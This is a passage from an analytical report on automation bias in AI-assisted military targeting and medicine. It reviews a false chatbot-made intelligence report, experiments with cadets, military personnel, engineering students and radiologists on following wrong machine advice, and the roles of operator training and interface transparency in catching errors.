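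Shortly before the operation, officials examined the intelligence more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it. One source called the report "entirely false", and another told CNN it almost started a war. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii that had supplied the original intelligence answered its questions.

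For the officers who received the finished report, the error was as hard to see as the one at Minab, because the format gave no hint that a chatbot had interpreted the manifest. The analyst had a much better chance of catching it, because they could compare the chatbot's answer with the original information. So part of the remedy for this error was training one person who worked early in the process. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that several of CNN's sources said younger analysts were more inclined to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. That is an impression from interviews, and nobody appears to have measured it.

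Officials caught this error because they went back to the underlying intelligence, which nobody did in time at Minab. They had stronger reasons to check because the claim was alarming, it concerned a single ship, and acting on it meant a confrontation with China. Reviewers had no comparable reason to check a military compound on a list of more than 1,000 targets.

Officials also told CNN that the government had no single set of standards for verifying what AI tools produce, and that pressure to deliver intelligence faster was growing. One source familiar with military policy said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces. A common rule could require every report to state which parts came from an AI tool and to attach the sources for those parts. The officers planning to board the ship would then have known from the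 start to read the manifest.

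## Do military personnel follow wrong advice?

Officers who know that a chatbot wrote part of a report may check that part or trust it without checking. Wartime cases cannot show how often each happens, because investigators mostly study the cases that ended badly. Measuring this requires experiments in which researchers deliberately include wrong advice.

Few researchers have tested whether military personnel follow wrong advice, and their results appear to conflict, partly because each team measured something different. American cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did. Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike when a machine had supplied the information. Australian cadets seemed to ignore an AI's labels, whether the labels were right or wrong.

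### Nine thousand civilians identify aircraft

The American study of cadets reused a task from an earlier survey of the public. That survey, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), showed pictures of aircraft to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used a guide to features such as wing and tail shape to say whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. They practised on five pictures without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to judge each of ten more pictures, in which parts of the aircraft were obscured.

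After most answers, an adviser gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still undergoing testing and training. They chose at random whether the advice was right, so even advisers described as extensively tested were wrong about half of the time.

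Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. They relied on it more when they had reason to doubt themselves. Those who had got none of the practice pictures right changed more than 25% of their answers on an AI's advice, compared with 18% for those who had got all five right.

The curve in the title relates people's background in AI to their chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice. Horowitz and Kahn measured background with a single index that combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. They suggest that people with almost no background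 in AI tend to distrust it, those with some background tend to rely on it too much, and those with the most strike a better balance.

The figures only partly support that interpretation. The 25% includes every change of answer, even when good advice led someone to correct a mistake. A person who changes answers often may therefore be gullible or may be using help sensibly. The top of the curve also depends on few people. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index where the highest score was 0.86, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions fully. Knowledge of AI was not randomly assigned, so participants who had more of it may also have differed in other ways.

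Among the survey participants who had least reason to trust their own skill, those with a stronger AI background made better use of an algorithm's corrections. Accuracy in this group rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%. This suggests that knowing about AI may help some people tell good advice from bad, as well as making them warier of it.

A more basic problem with treating the survey as a test of bias is that participants did little better than chance on the practice pictures. They got an average of 2.65 out of five right, or 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone who is guessing has no reason to prefer their own answer to that of an extensively tested adviser.

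### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains many of the US Army's officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They saw reasons to expect the cadets to do either better or worse. Officers under pressure to decide fast might rely too much on a machine, especially if they knew little about how it worked. But cadets study military technology and expect to depend on it in combat, which gives them a motive to learn its limits.

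The main test covered only AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer. Cadets changed their answers to match wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), compared with 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) for civilians.

Both percentages understate how often participants followed wrong advice when they received it, because the totals include trials in which the advice was right. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds and received an AI's advice in about 44% of all rounds, which gives roughly 519 trials, close to the 516 in the test. The same calculation gives about 1,580 for the civilians. Since half of the advice was right, only about half of these trials offered any chance to follow wrong advice.

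A better guide is a statistical model in the same paper that uses only the trials with wrong advice. It estimates that cadets followed the advice in 8.3% of these trials (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and civilians in 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). The model adjusts for practice scores, AI background, beliefs about AI, age and sex, and accounts for each person contributing several trials. After these adjustments, a gap this large would arise by chance in about one in 90 studies.

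These rates may understate how often wrong advice makes people give up a right answer. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice could change an answer only if it was right, but the rates also include cases where the participant's first answer was already wrong. If participants were right at first as often on the timed pictures as on the practice ones, cadets gave up a right answer in about 11% of the cases where AI advice contradicted it, and civilians in about 35%. These estimates are rough because the timed pictures were harder, but they suggest that the gap between cadets and civilians is at least as large as in the published figures.

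### Why the cadets did better

Skill at the task is an obvious explanation. During practice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%. Someone who can see that the tail has the wrong shape has good reason to ignore the algorithm, whatever they think of algorithms in general, while someone who can't see the difference may as well follow it.

The gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores. But five pictures are a crude measure of skill, since someone who guesses every time will get four or five right nearly 20% of the time. The model has therefore probably not adjusted for all of the difference in skill.

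The groups also took the survey at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue that this matters little, because identifying an aircraft from its shape requires no knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. They are probably right that the gap didn't affect how well people identified the aircraft. But people's readiness to believe a machine may have changed over those three years, as many of them began using chatbots and saw them make mistakes.

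The civilians came from nine countries, and 57% of them were women, compared with 28% of the cadets. Of the 529 cadets the researchers reached through a compulsory course, 236 volunteered and completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit, so the sample may lean towards more diligent cadets. These differences make it hard to say what caused the result, but they don't show that it is wrong.

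Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their own model gives little support to the idea that exposure to AI matters. The cadets scored much higher than the civilians on AI background (0.41 against 0.25), but once the model controlled for who was a cadet, AI background did not predict whether a person followed wrong advice. This fits poorly with the curve from the earlier survey, although that curve counted changes of every kind.

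The cadets paid attention to what the researchers told them about the adviser. Across right and wrong advice together, they changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in training. For the civilians, the description made almost no difference (11.7% and 11.4%). These rates should be treated with some caution because they are about half those the paper gives elsewhere for changes of answer (14% for cadets and 23% for civilians), although the ratio between the groups is similar in both sets.

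In the same comparison, both groups changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. Cadets did so in 6.5% of cases when the advice came from an AI and 6.1% when it came from a human analyst. For civilians, the figures were 12.1% for an AI and 11.1% for a human. Apparent automation bias in this task may therefore be a general willingness to take advice.

In a questionnaire, the cadets also appeared to like AI without thinking it superior. They were more likely than the civilians to call it exciting and to see many useful applications. But cadets who disagreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by 7 percentage points. Among the civilians, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 points.

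### What the aversion figure counts

The study also reports that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin conclude that both groups reject right advice far more often than they follow wrong advice, and that whatever protects cadets from following wrong advice does not make them less likely to reject right advice. If that were true, it would be strong evidence that operators trust machines too little.

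The totals suggest that these figures measure something other than aversion. The published numbers make sense only if they include trials in which a cadet correctly called an aircraft an enemy, the algorithm agreed, and the cadet kept the answer.

About 258 of the cadets' 516 trials came with right advice. With two possible answers, a cadet can reject right advice only after giving a wrong answer. The 229 supposed rejections would mean that cadets first answered wrongly in nearly nine out of ten of those trials, although they had been right in 77% of the practice rounds. The civilians' 718 rejections in roughly 796 such trials imply a similarly implausible rate of wrong first answers. The paper describes selecting only the trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But the cadets' 516 trials and the civilians' 1,592 are close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice,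 so the selection does not seem to have been applied to these counts.

If so, the two groups have nearly the same "aversion" rate because about half of the advice was correct in both groups, and most people who received correct advice kept the answer they had already given. The comparison between aversion and automation bias also fails, because keeping an answer that the machine has just confirmed is not an error. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin caution that people may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the machine, but counting confirmed answers as aversion is a more basic problem.

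The finding about wrong advice is more reliable, because people were counted as following the advice only if they changed an answer. But on its own it does not show whether the cadets were more discerning, like operator C in the worked example, or just harder to persuade, like operator B. They changed fewer answers overall, which fits either description. Telling the two apart would require comparing the share of wrong advice that people rejected with the share of right advice that they rejected, using only the trials in which the AI disagreed with them.

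### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

A much larger study used people and software closer to real targeting. In *Black Box Warfare*, Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky (2026) built a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. According to an outline of the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants in a simulated operation would assess intelligence about a target from either an AI or human analysts, and the researchers would compare how much they deferred to each.

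Shereshevsky writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The abstract, which the security specialist Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, attributes the change to "explainable AI" features and says that these also led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

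According to a reader's summary of the paper in a comment under Schneier's post, each proposed strike in the second experiment came with three pieces of source data. The commenter also reports that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and political conservatives. If the summary is accurate, an operator's own attitudes can affect approval whether the advice comes from a machine or a person.

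The result does not fit the expectation that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. But the abstract, the project outline and Shereshevsky's account all describe how willing people were to approve strikes. None of them mentions a recommendation that the researchers knew to be wrong, or reports how many errors participants caught. Unless the experiments included such recommendations, they did not test whether participants could detect errors.

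The Israeli experiments compared people's reliance on a machine with their reliance on a human officer. A finding of "no automation bias" therefore doesn't rule out that people relied on the machine more than its accuracy warranted. Suppose participants approve 90% of the strikes that officers propose and 80% of those that a machine proposes, but only 70% of the machine's proposals are right. The comparison with officers would show aversion to the machine, even though participants had approved at least a third of its wrong proposals.

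If the machine's recommendations were sound, the extra detail helped people overcome an unjustified reluctance, but if some were unsound, it might have made a bad strike look well supported. An experiment could distinguish these effects by attaching explanations to both right and wrong recommendations and checking whether people became better at telling them apart.

Another commenter on Schneier's post asked how the findings fit with the reports about Lavender, and wondered whether people behave differently when researchers are watching, which may well be true. An experiment that records responses to a few simulated strikes can also miss a habit that forms over weeks, like the one B. described.

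### Australian cadets and labelled video

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, tested how 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy decided whether to shoot, in August and September 2024. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and controlled a simulated remote weapon with a mouse. They had to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission in an area where some civilians carried weapons. In each clip a stranger appeared, holding a rifle or a camera in one series and a gun or a phone in the other. The rules allowed participants to fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

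One group of clips had correct labels, another had incorrect labels, and a third had none. The labels were like those that object-recognition software adds to video, with a box around each object and a word naming it. If the cadets had deferred to the software, incorrect labels should have led them to shoot harmless people or spare dangerous ones.

The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the cadets decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the cadets mostly trusted their own eyes. They point out that one likely reason is that the briefing had told the cadets the labels could be wrong, and some may have decided to ignore them.

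The study showed no sign of strong deference, but with 81 participants it could easily have missed an effect. For example, the estimate for correct labels in one set of clips was 0.44, with a standard error of 0.39. That is compatible with anything from lowering the odds of a correct decision by about a quarter to more than tripling them, compared with the average clip.

Its other results are more troubling than the discussion of the labels suggests. In the first series, the object in the stranger's hands had a very large effect on the cadets' decisions. The coefficients for the sharper footage, converted into probabilities and averaged over the other conditions, imply that the cadets decided correctly in about 93% of the clips with a rifle but only 29% of those with a camera. They therefore shot the person with the camera about seven times in ten. In the second series, by contrast, they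 decided correctly in about 94% of the clips with a phone.

An accurate label could help the cadets much more in the camera clips, where most of them were wrong, than in the phone clips, where they could already see what they needed to. A "camera" label is in effect a warning not to shoot, and ignoring it is the kind of under-reliance that kills civilians. The study doesn't show how often the cadets ignored such warnings, because its model estimated the effect of labels across rifle and camera clips together. A separate estimate for the camera clips would be more useful.

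### A simulation in which people deferred far more

Holbrook and colleagues got a very different result in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, civilian participants in a simulated drone mission tried to tell enemies from civilians and decided whether to kill each target. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, so its opinion contained no information. Participants still reversed their decisions in most cases where it disagreed, which made them much less accurate.

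The participants saw the images only briefly and could not look again when the robot disagreed with them. They were also civilians without the cadets' training. The experiments show that people can follow worthless advice even when deciding whether to kill, at least when the decision is simulated and they are unsure of what they saw.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments. For the West Point cadets, it uses the model's estimates because these cover only trials with wrong advice.

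| Participants | Was some advice wrong? | Could they check it? | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 civilians, aircraft pictures | Yes, about half | Only in the easier rounds | Any change of answer | Changed in 23% of rounds with advice |
| 236 West Point cadets, same task | Yes, about half | Yes, in the rounds analysed | Changes to match wrong advice | 8%, against 18% for similar civilians |
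| 2,015 Israeli personnel, replica system | None reported | Amount of detail varied | Approval of strikes | Lower for the machine than for human officers |
| 81 Australian cadets, video clips | Yes, some labels | Yes, by watching the video | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire | No significant effect of labels |
| Civilians, drone simulation | Yes, at random | No, they relied on memory | Reversals after the robot disagreed | Reversed in most cases |

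These results do not contradict one another, because the experiments tested different things. The Israeli personnel could have been more reluctant to approve strikes proposed by a machine than by a human and still have missed the machine's errors. The West Point cadets could have resisted wrong advice while treating human and machine advisers alike. None of the experiments properly tested omission errors. At West Point, for instance, participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers, so the study could not show whether getting no advice from a machine reassures people.

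Whether people could check the advice best explains the remaining differences among studies that deliberately gave wrong advice. The West Point cadets could compare a wing with a guide, and most were good at it. The Australians could watch the stranger's hands. In the drone simulation, participants had only their memory of a brief image, and they followed the wrong advice. Skill also matters because evidence on a screen is of little use to someone who cannot interpret it.

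Real targeting includes both situations. An analyst can look at the truck in a yellow box, much as a cadet looks at a picture of an aircraft, but can rarely check a wrong name from Lavender or an outdated record like Minab's that way. The more encouraging experiments are therefore most informative about errors that an operator can see.

The timing of the advice probably matters too. In the aircraft task, people committed to an answer before they heard the advice, so they had a position to defend. In most targeting, operators see the machine's answer first and may never form their own, so they might follow wrong advice more often than the cadets did. The Australian labels appeared while participants were still deciding and had no clear effect, but those participants had heard that the labels might be wrong.

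Another difference is how often the machine fails. The AI in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time over ten rounds, and participants never saw it build a record of success. Armed forces would be unlikely to field a system with that error rate. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera which, like the research Coco relies on, links over-reliance to consistently accurate automation. A survey with a median length of 12 minutes was unlikely to produce much of that complacency.

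Higher stakes may affect operators in more than one way. The Israeli participants became more reluctant to trust the machine as the expected collateral damage rose, which fits the earlier research on algorithm aversion. But the deaths were imaginary, and so was the danger to the participants' own side. Such danger can make people more willing to fire, as it did on the Vincennes.

Finally, the participants in these studies were free to decide for themselves, unlike the Lavender officers. A cadet who spots the machine's mistakes in a study may still approve such mistakes later in a unit whose policy discourages checking. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin accept that procedures which tell personnel to trust an algorithm too much could cause errors even if no individual is biased. They suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory, where researchers could, for example, let one participant decide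 how thoroughly the team should check advice and see whether the others keep to that when the advice looks wrong.

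## Does training help operators catch errors?

The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, but the two groups differ in too many ways to show how a training course would affect operators. To measure that effect, researchers have to train some people and not others, then give both groups wrong advice. A laboratory in Berlin has done something close to this with engineering students and a simulated spacecraft. Several recent medical trials are similar but have no untrained group.

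Training can mean several things. An analyst can practise the underlying task, such as recognising vehicles in infrared images, with the machine switched off. A course can explain how the system works and when it fails. Trainers can mix deliberately wrong recommendations, known as seeded errors, into an exercise. Or they can warn operators that people tend to defer to machines.

| Training | What the operator gains | Expected effect |
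|---|---|---|
| Skill at the task itself | Recognises evidence that contradicts the machine | Higher sensitivity |
| Knowledge of the system | Knows which recommendations deserve more doubt | Higher sensitivity if the knowledge is specific, otherwise a changed threshold |
| Practice with seeded errors | Has experience of the machine being wrong | More checking, and higher sensitivity where a check reveals the error |
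| Warnings about automation bias | Knows about a general human tendency | Less doubt needed to reject, and perhaps more checking |

Checking more recommendations can raise an operator's sensitivity (d′) even if the operator's judgement stays the same. In an invented example, an analyst who opens the evidence file rejects 70% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones, and she approves every recommendation whose file she doesn't open. If she opens half of the files, she rejects 35% of the wrong recommendations and 2.5% of the right ones, for a d′ of about 1.6. If training persuades her to open 90%, she rejects 63% and 4.5%, and d′ rises to about 2.0. Opening more files doesn't raise d′ when the evidence looks the same for right and wrong recommendations.

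### Practice with a machine that fails

In the Berlin experiments, students supervised a simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. Students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds. This let the researchers record which readings each student had looked at. The students also had to divide their attention between this work and two side tasks.

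*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an early experiment in which some students met false diagnoses from a diagnostic aid during practice, while others were only told that the aid might fail. The students who had met false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Students who checked less were also more likely to follow a false diagnosis, but this link does not prove that the training reduced the number who did so.

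Bahner and colleagues then tested a different failure on 23 students. During an hour of practice, the aid failed to report two of ten faults to one group and worked perfectly for the other. The researchers had warned both groups that it might fail and told them to cross-check. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. The first time it missed a fault, 18% of the students who had practised with misses overlooked the fault too, compared with 80% of the others. The groups were small (the percentages match two people out of 11 and eight out of ten), but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance.

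When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the two groups did about equally well (18% and 22% overlooked it). The warned group had apparently learned from one real failure what the other group had learned in practice. In targeting, such a failure could kill people, and an analyst may never find out that she approved the wrong building.

The last fault came with a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. The two groups did so about equally often, so practice with missed faults had not noticeably protected students against wrong advice. Likewise, students in the early experiment who had met false diagnoses did not watch the system more closely while the aid reported nothing wrong. With so few participants, Bahner and colleagues could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, both experiments suggest that people learn to distrust the function that failed but continue to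 trust the aid's other functions.

An exercise full of mislabelled trucks may therefore not prepare an analyst for a map that omits a clinic. She would also need practice with cases where the system fails to raise an alert when it should. At Minab, staff who expected Maven to flag outdated records would have needed this kind of practice. But Bahner and colleagues consider the narrow effect desirable. If distrust stays with the function that failed, an operator who learns to doubt strike recommendations won't necessarily start ignoring warnings about civilians.

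*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a larger experiment that directly tested responses to wrong advice. Eighty-eight engineering students were randomly assigned to four groups. All had spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand and had passed a test. For half of them, the aid gave a false diagnosis at the start of the working session. Each student then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a false one.

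| Students who followed the final false diagnosis | After five correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

An early failure therefore seems to have cut commission errors by about three quarters. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on a difference of seven people, and by an exact test, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 20. The failure also came in the same session as the test, at most about two hours earlier, so the experiment shows the effect of a recent surprise more than that of a course completed months before. Both errors in the group with an earlier failure came after the longer run of correct diagnoses. That might mean the effect was fading, but two people are far too few to tell.

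Students who had seen the aid fail opened 97% of the information needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92% for those who had not. They took no measurably longer to decide. Neither Berlin experiment measured how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so d′ cannot be calculated. Greater sensitivity is the likelier explanation, because the readings showed whether the diagnosis was wrong. An analyst reviewing a name from Lavender may find nothing in the file that shows so clearly whether the system is wrong.

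Trainers also have to choose how often the machine should fail in exercises. An operator with B's rates from the worked example rejects 71% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. In an exercise where one recommendation in five is wrong, this operator rejects about one right recommendation for every error caught. If only one recommendation in 100 is wrong in real work and the operator keeps the same threshold, that rises to about 28 right recommendations rejected per error caught. Trainees would need to know that the exercise contains far more errors than they should expect on duty.

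### Looking without seeing

In the larger Berlin experiment, five of the 11 students who followed the false diagnosis had opened all the evidence against it. Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided, then asked what the student had looked at and how the readings related to one another. They concluded that four of the five had checked with little or no awareness of what the readings showed, and compared this to looking at something without seeing it.

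This limits what an order to check the evidence can achieve. An armed force that audits its analysts by counting the files they open would have rated these students as careful. Trainers would have to ask people what the evidence showed, as the researchers did, and not only whether they had opened it. For instance, a trainer could stop an exercise after an analyst approves a target and ask for the date of the satellite image and the strongest reason to doubt the target.

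### Skill at the task itself

All the Berlin students could diagnose the faults by hand, but 20% of those who had not experienced an earlier failure still followed the false diagnosis. The experiment had no unskilled group for comparison, so it does not show how much their skill helped.

Radiologists are a closer comparison to imagery analysts, because both search pictures for small signs. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate. Each came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the product a good reputation, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

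| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced when the suggestion was wrong, and slightly better when it was right. If they had simply been more suspicious of the machine, they would probably have been less accurate when it was right. They therefore seem more like operator C, who can tell good advice from bad, than operator B, who rejects more of everything. A supervisor who saw only the results for right suggestions would hardly have noticed a difference between the groups.

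Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of their ratings right when the suggestions were wrong. The study also did not test training. Very experienced radiologists have spent years in the job, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. An armed force cannot assume that a few weeks of image practice would have the same effect.

A smaller simulation with 20 radiology residents, doctors still training in the specialty, also suggests that training helps. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a "marked protective effect" of a higher level of training, with an odds ratio of 0.09. If the AI misled junior residents half of the time, that ratio would mean it misled senior ones about 8% of the time. The residents read written descriptions of cases instead of images, and according to the paper, the result needs confirmation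 in larger groups. An effect this large in a sample this small often shrinks when someone repeats the study.

### Knowledge of the system and warnings about bias

Many proposals for reducing over-reliance start with explaining AI to its users. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends teaching people what AI systems can do and where they fail, and suggests giving them reports on how a model is likely to behave. It points out that an 85% score on a standard test means little to an ordinary user. Similarly, an overall accuracy figure for a target-recognition system does little to help an analyst decide which recommendations to doubt.

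General lessons about AI can increase knowledge without improving the particular ability that matters. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who learned about language models by role-playing how developers train them scored higher on a scale of AI literacy than a control group (55.2 against 51.4), with a large difference in understanding data. But the two groups rated their ability to recognise persuasion by AI almost equally, at 5.5 and 5.4. Self-ratings are a weak measure, because people can get better at recognising persuasion without knowing it, or become more confident without getting better.

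*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial that used deliberate errors instead of self-ratings to measure automation bias among physicians who use ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either sound suggestions or suggestions containing serious mistakes. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, and the group with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning.

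So 20 hours of instruction did not fully protect these physicians from wrong advice. It may still have helped them, perhaps a great deal, but every participant had taken the course, so there were no untrained physicians to compare them with. Another trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation because all 60 physicians had received training on language models before they were randomised.

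The evidence on warnings is harder to interpret. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". If "prevented" means prevented completely, this is consistent with the Berlin results, in which an early failure made errors less common but did not eliminate them. But the conclusion is too pessimistic as advice to an armed force, because a measure that reduced wrong approvals from 20% to 5%, for example, would be well worth having.

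In the Berlin experiments, the students who had only heard a warning did badly when the aid first failed. This shows that experiencing a failure had a benefit beyond that of a warning. The experiments had no unwarned group, so they can't show whether the warning itself helped. A warning takes only a minute to give, so even a small effect might justify it, provided that nobody treats it as a substitute for practice.

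Yee-Kuang Heng, writing about decisions to go to war, argues that AI literacy should be combined with habits of questioning a group's assumptions and with institutions that leave an audit trail. Heng does not test this in a trial, but the argument addresses a weakness in purely individual training, because an analyst who has learned to doubt a recommendation still needs colleagues who will listen.

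### When the lesson wears off or goes out of date

Operators may lose the skills they need to check a machine if it does the work for them. In another experiment with the Berlin simulator, students who kept doing more of the work themselves got better at controlling the system by hand, but students whose aid also carried out the repairs did not. The researchers found no significant loss in the ability to diagnose faults, perhaps because students kept checking the aid's diagnoses. If the same holds for analysts, those who regularly examine the images should keep their skill longer than those who only approve labels. An armed force could also have analysts identify some targets before seeing the machine's answer, which would exercise the skill and show whether it was declining.

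Software updates can also make an operator's knowledge outdated. For example, any course that taught staff what Maven does not check would have needed revision when Palantir updated the system after the Minab strike.

Suppliers and buyers both have reasons to play down such changes. Christianson and colleagues describe how Boeing wrote flight-control software that made the 737 Max handle like an older 737, although its new engine position had changed how it flew. Boeing could then market the aircraft as an update instead of a new type, which would have required much more pilot training at considerable cost. An armed force at war would have an even stronger reason to call a change minor, since retraining takes analysts away from their work. It could partly prevent this by deciding in advance which changes require a new test, such as a new data source or a new model for recognising vehicles.

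People also carry expectations from one system to another. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system came to trust it, then placed the same trust in other systems that could be less capable. They also note that drivers often learn new functions by using them, and can develop misunderstandings after only a few trips. An analyst who moves from a reliable program for finding ships to a less reliable one for finding people might make the same mistake, and her years of experience would make it harder for colleagues to notice.

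Some units introduce the technology gradually so that people learn it before they depend on it. In 2023, Christianson and colleagues described the US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which was developing electronic warfare systems that adapt to new threats. The wing planned to use machine learning first to speed up the reprogramming of aircraft software, which could take years, so that engineers and operators would become familiar with it before any use in combat. This approach gives people time to learn how a system fails, but only if failures occur during the trial period and someone tells them about those failures.

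Familiarity and hours of instruction are poor measures of whether operators are ready. A better qualification test would give operators recommendations that the examiners know to be right or wrong, including errors the operators had not practised on, and report how many right and how many wrong recommendations each operator rejected.

### A trial that would settle the matter

The medical trial could have tested the course itself by adding a group of physicians who had not yet taken it. Researchers would assign both the course and the flawed advice at random, then see whether flawed advice did less harm to the trained group. For targeting, they could give four groups of military analysts one of the four kinds of training each and a fifth group none, then have all five review the same recommendations on a copy of a real system.

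The seeded errors would have to include some that the training had not covered, such as outdated records for analysts who had practised only on mislabelled vehicles. Researchers would test the analysts soon after the course and again several months later, once the analysts had worked with a system that was usually right. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) show that a training experiment can include such a follow-up. They trained 25 people on a simulated life-support system, teaching them either procedures or how the system worked, and measured how well the skills lasted.

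Researchers would also have to count how many wrong recommendations people rejected and how many right ones, because either figure alone can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on ways of presenting AI advice, people followed 67.8% of the correct advice in one condition and 77.4% in another. But they overrode less of the wrong advice in the second condition, 35.4% compared with 43.8%. Calculated from these rates, sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people told correct advice from wrong advice, was low in both conditions, at about 0.3 and 0.4. The main difference was that people in the second condition accepted advice more readily, whether it was right or wrong. Training could likewise make operators more or less willing to accept advice without making them much better at judging it.

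Such a trial would need many participants or a lot of their time. If each analyst saw only one wrong recommendation, as the students in the larger Berlin experiment did at the end of their session, researchers would need about 200 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in errors from 20% to 10%. Five groups would require 1,000 analysts. Fewer would be needed if each saw more errors, but errors in quick succession would make everyone more alert. At a realistic rate of one error in 100, each analyst would have to review 1,000 recommendations to see ten errors. At a minute each, that would take about 17 hours, or a little over two working days.

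## Do more transparent interfaces help?

The Berlin students could catch a false diagnosis because they could see the readings that contradicted it with one click. A targeting officer who sees only a label and a score can't make that kind of check, however well she has trained. Transparency is how much the interface shows of the system's sources, reasoning, confidence and limits. In experiments on military-type tasks, more transparency has usually helped people accept right advice, but it has helped them reject wrong advice much less consistently.

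### What an interface can show

Different kinds of information can expose different errors. The examples in this table concern a building that software proposes as a target.

| What the interface shows | Example | Error it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and their age | "Two images, the later from 2017" | An outdated record |
| Confidence | "Military, 92%" | A borderline classification, if the score is low |
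| Reasoning | "Antennas on roof, guarded gate" | A feature that the software misread |
| Predicted consequences | "No protected site within 200 metres" | A clinic missing from the map |
| Known limits | "Does not check for changes of use" | None directly, but the operator knows what to check elsewhere |
| Alternatives | "Could also be a fire station" | An innocent cause of the resemblance |

The best-known model for organising such information comes from a 2014 report by Chen and colleagues for the US Army Research Laboratory. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017) describes its three levels. Level 1 covers what the software is trying to do and what it proposes. Level 2 adds the software's reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds what the software expects to happen next and how likely it is to be wrong. The levels follow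 an older theory that people keep track of a changing situation by noticing things, understanding them and then predicting what will follow.

Chen and colleagues intended designers to show operators enough to supervise the software without overloading them. An operator who is short of time might need only the proposal and its likely outcome, without the reasoning in between.

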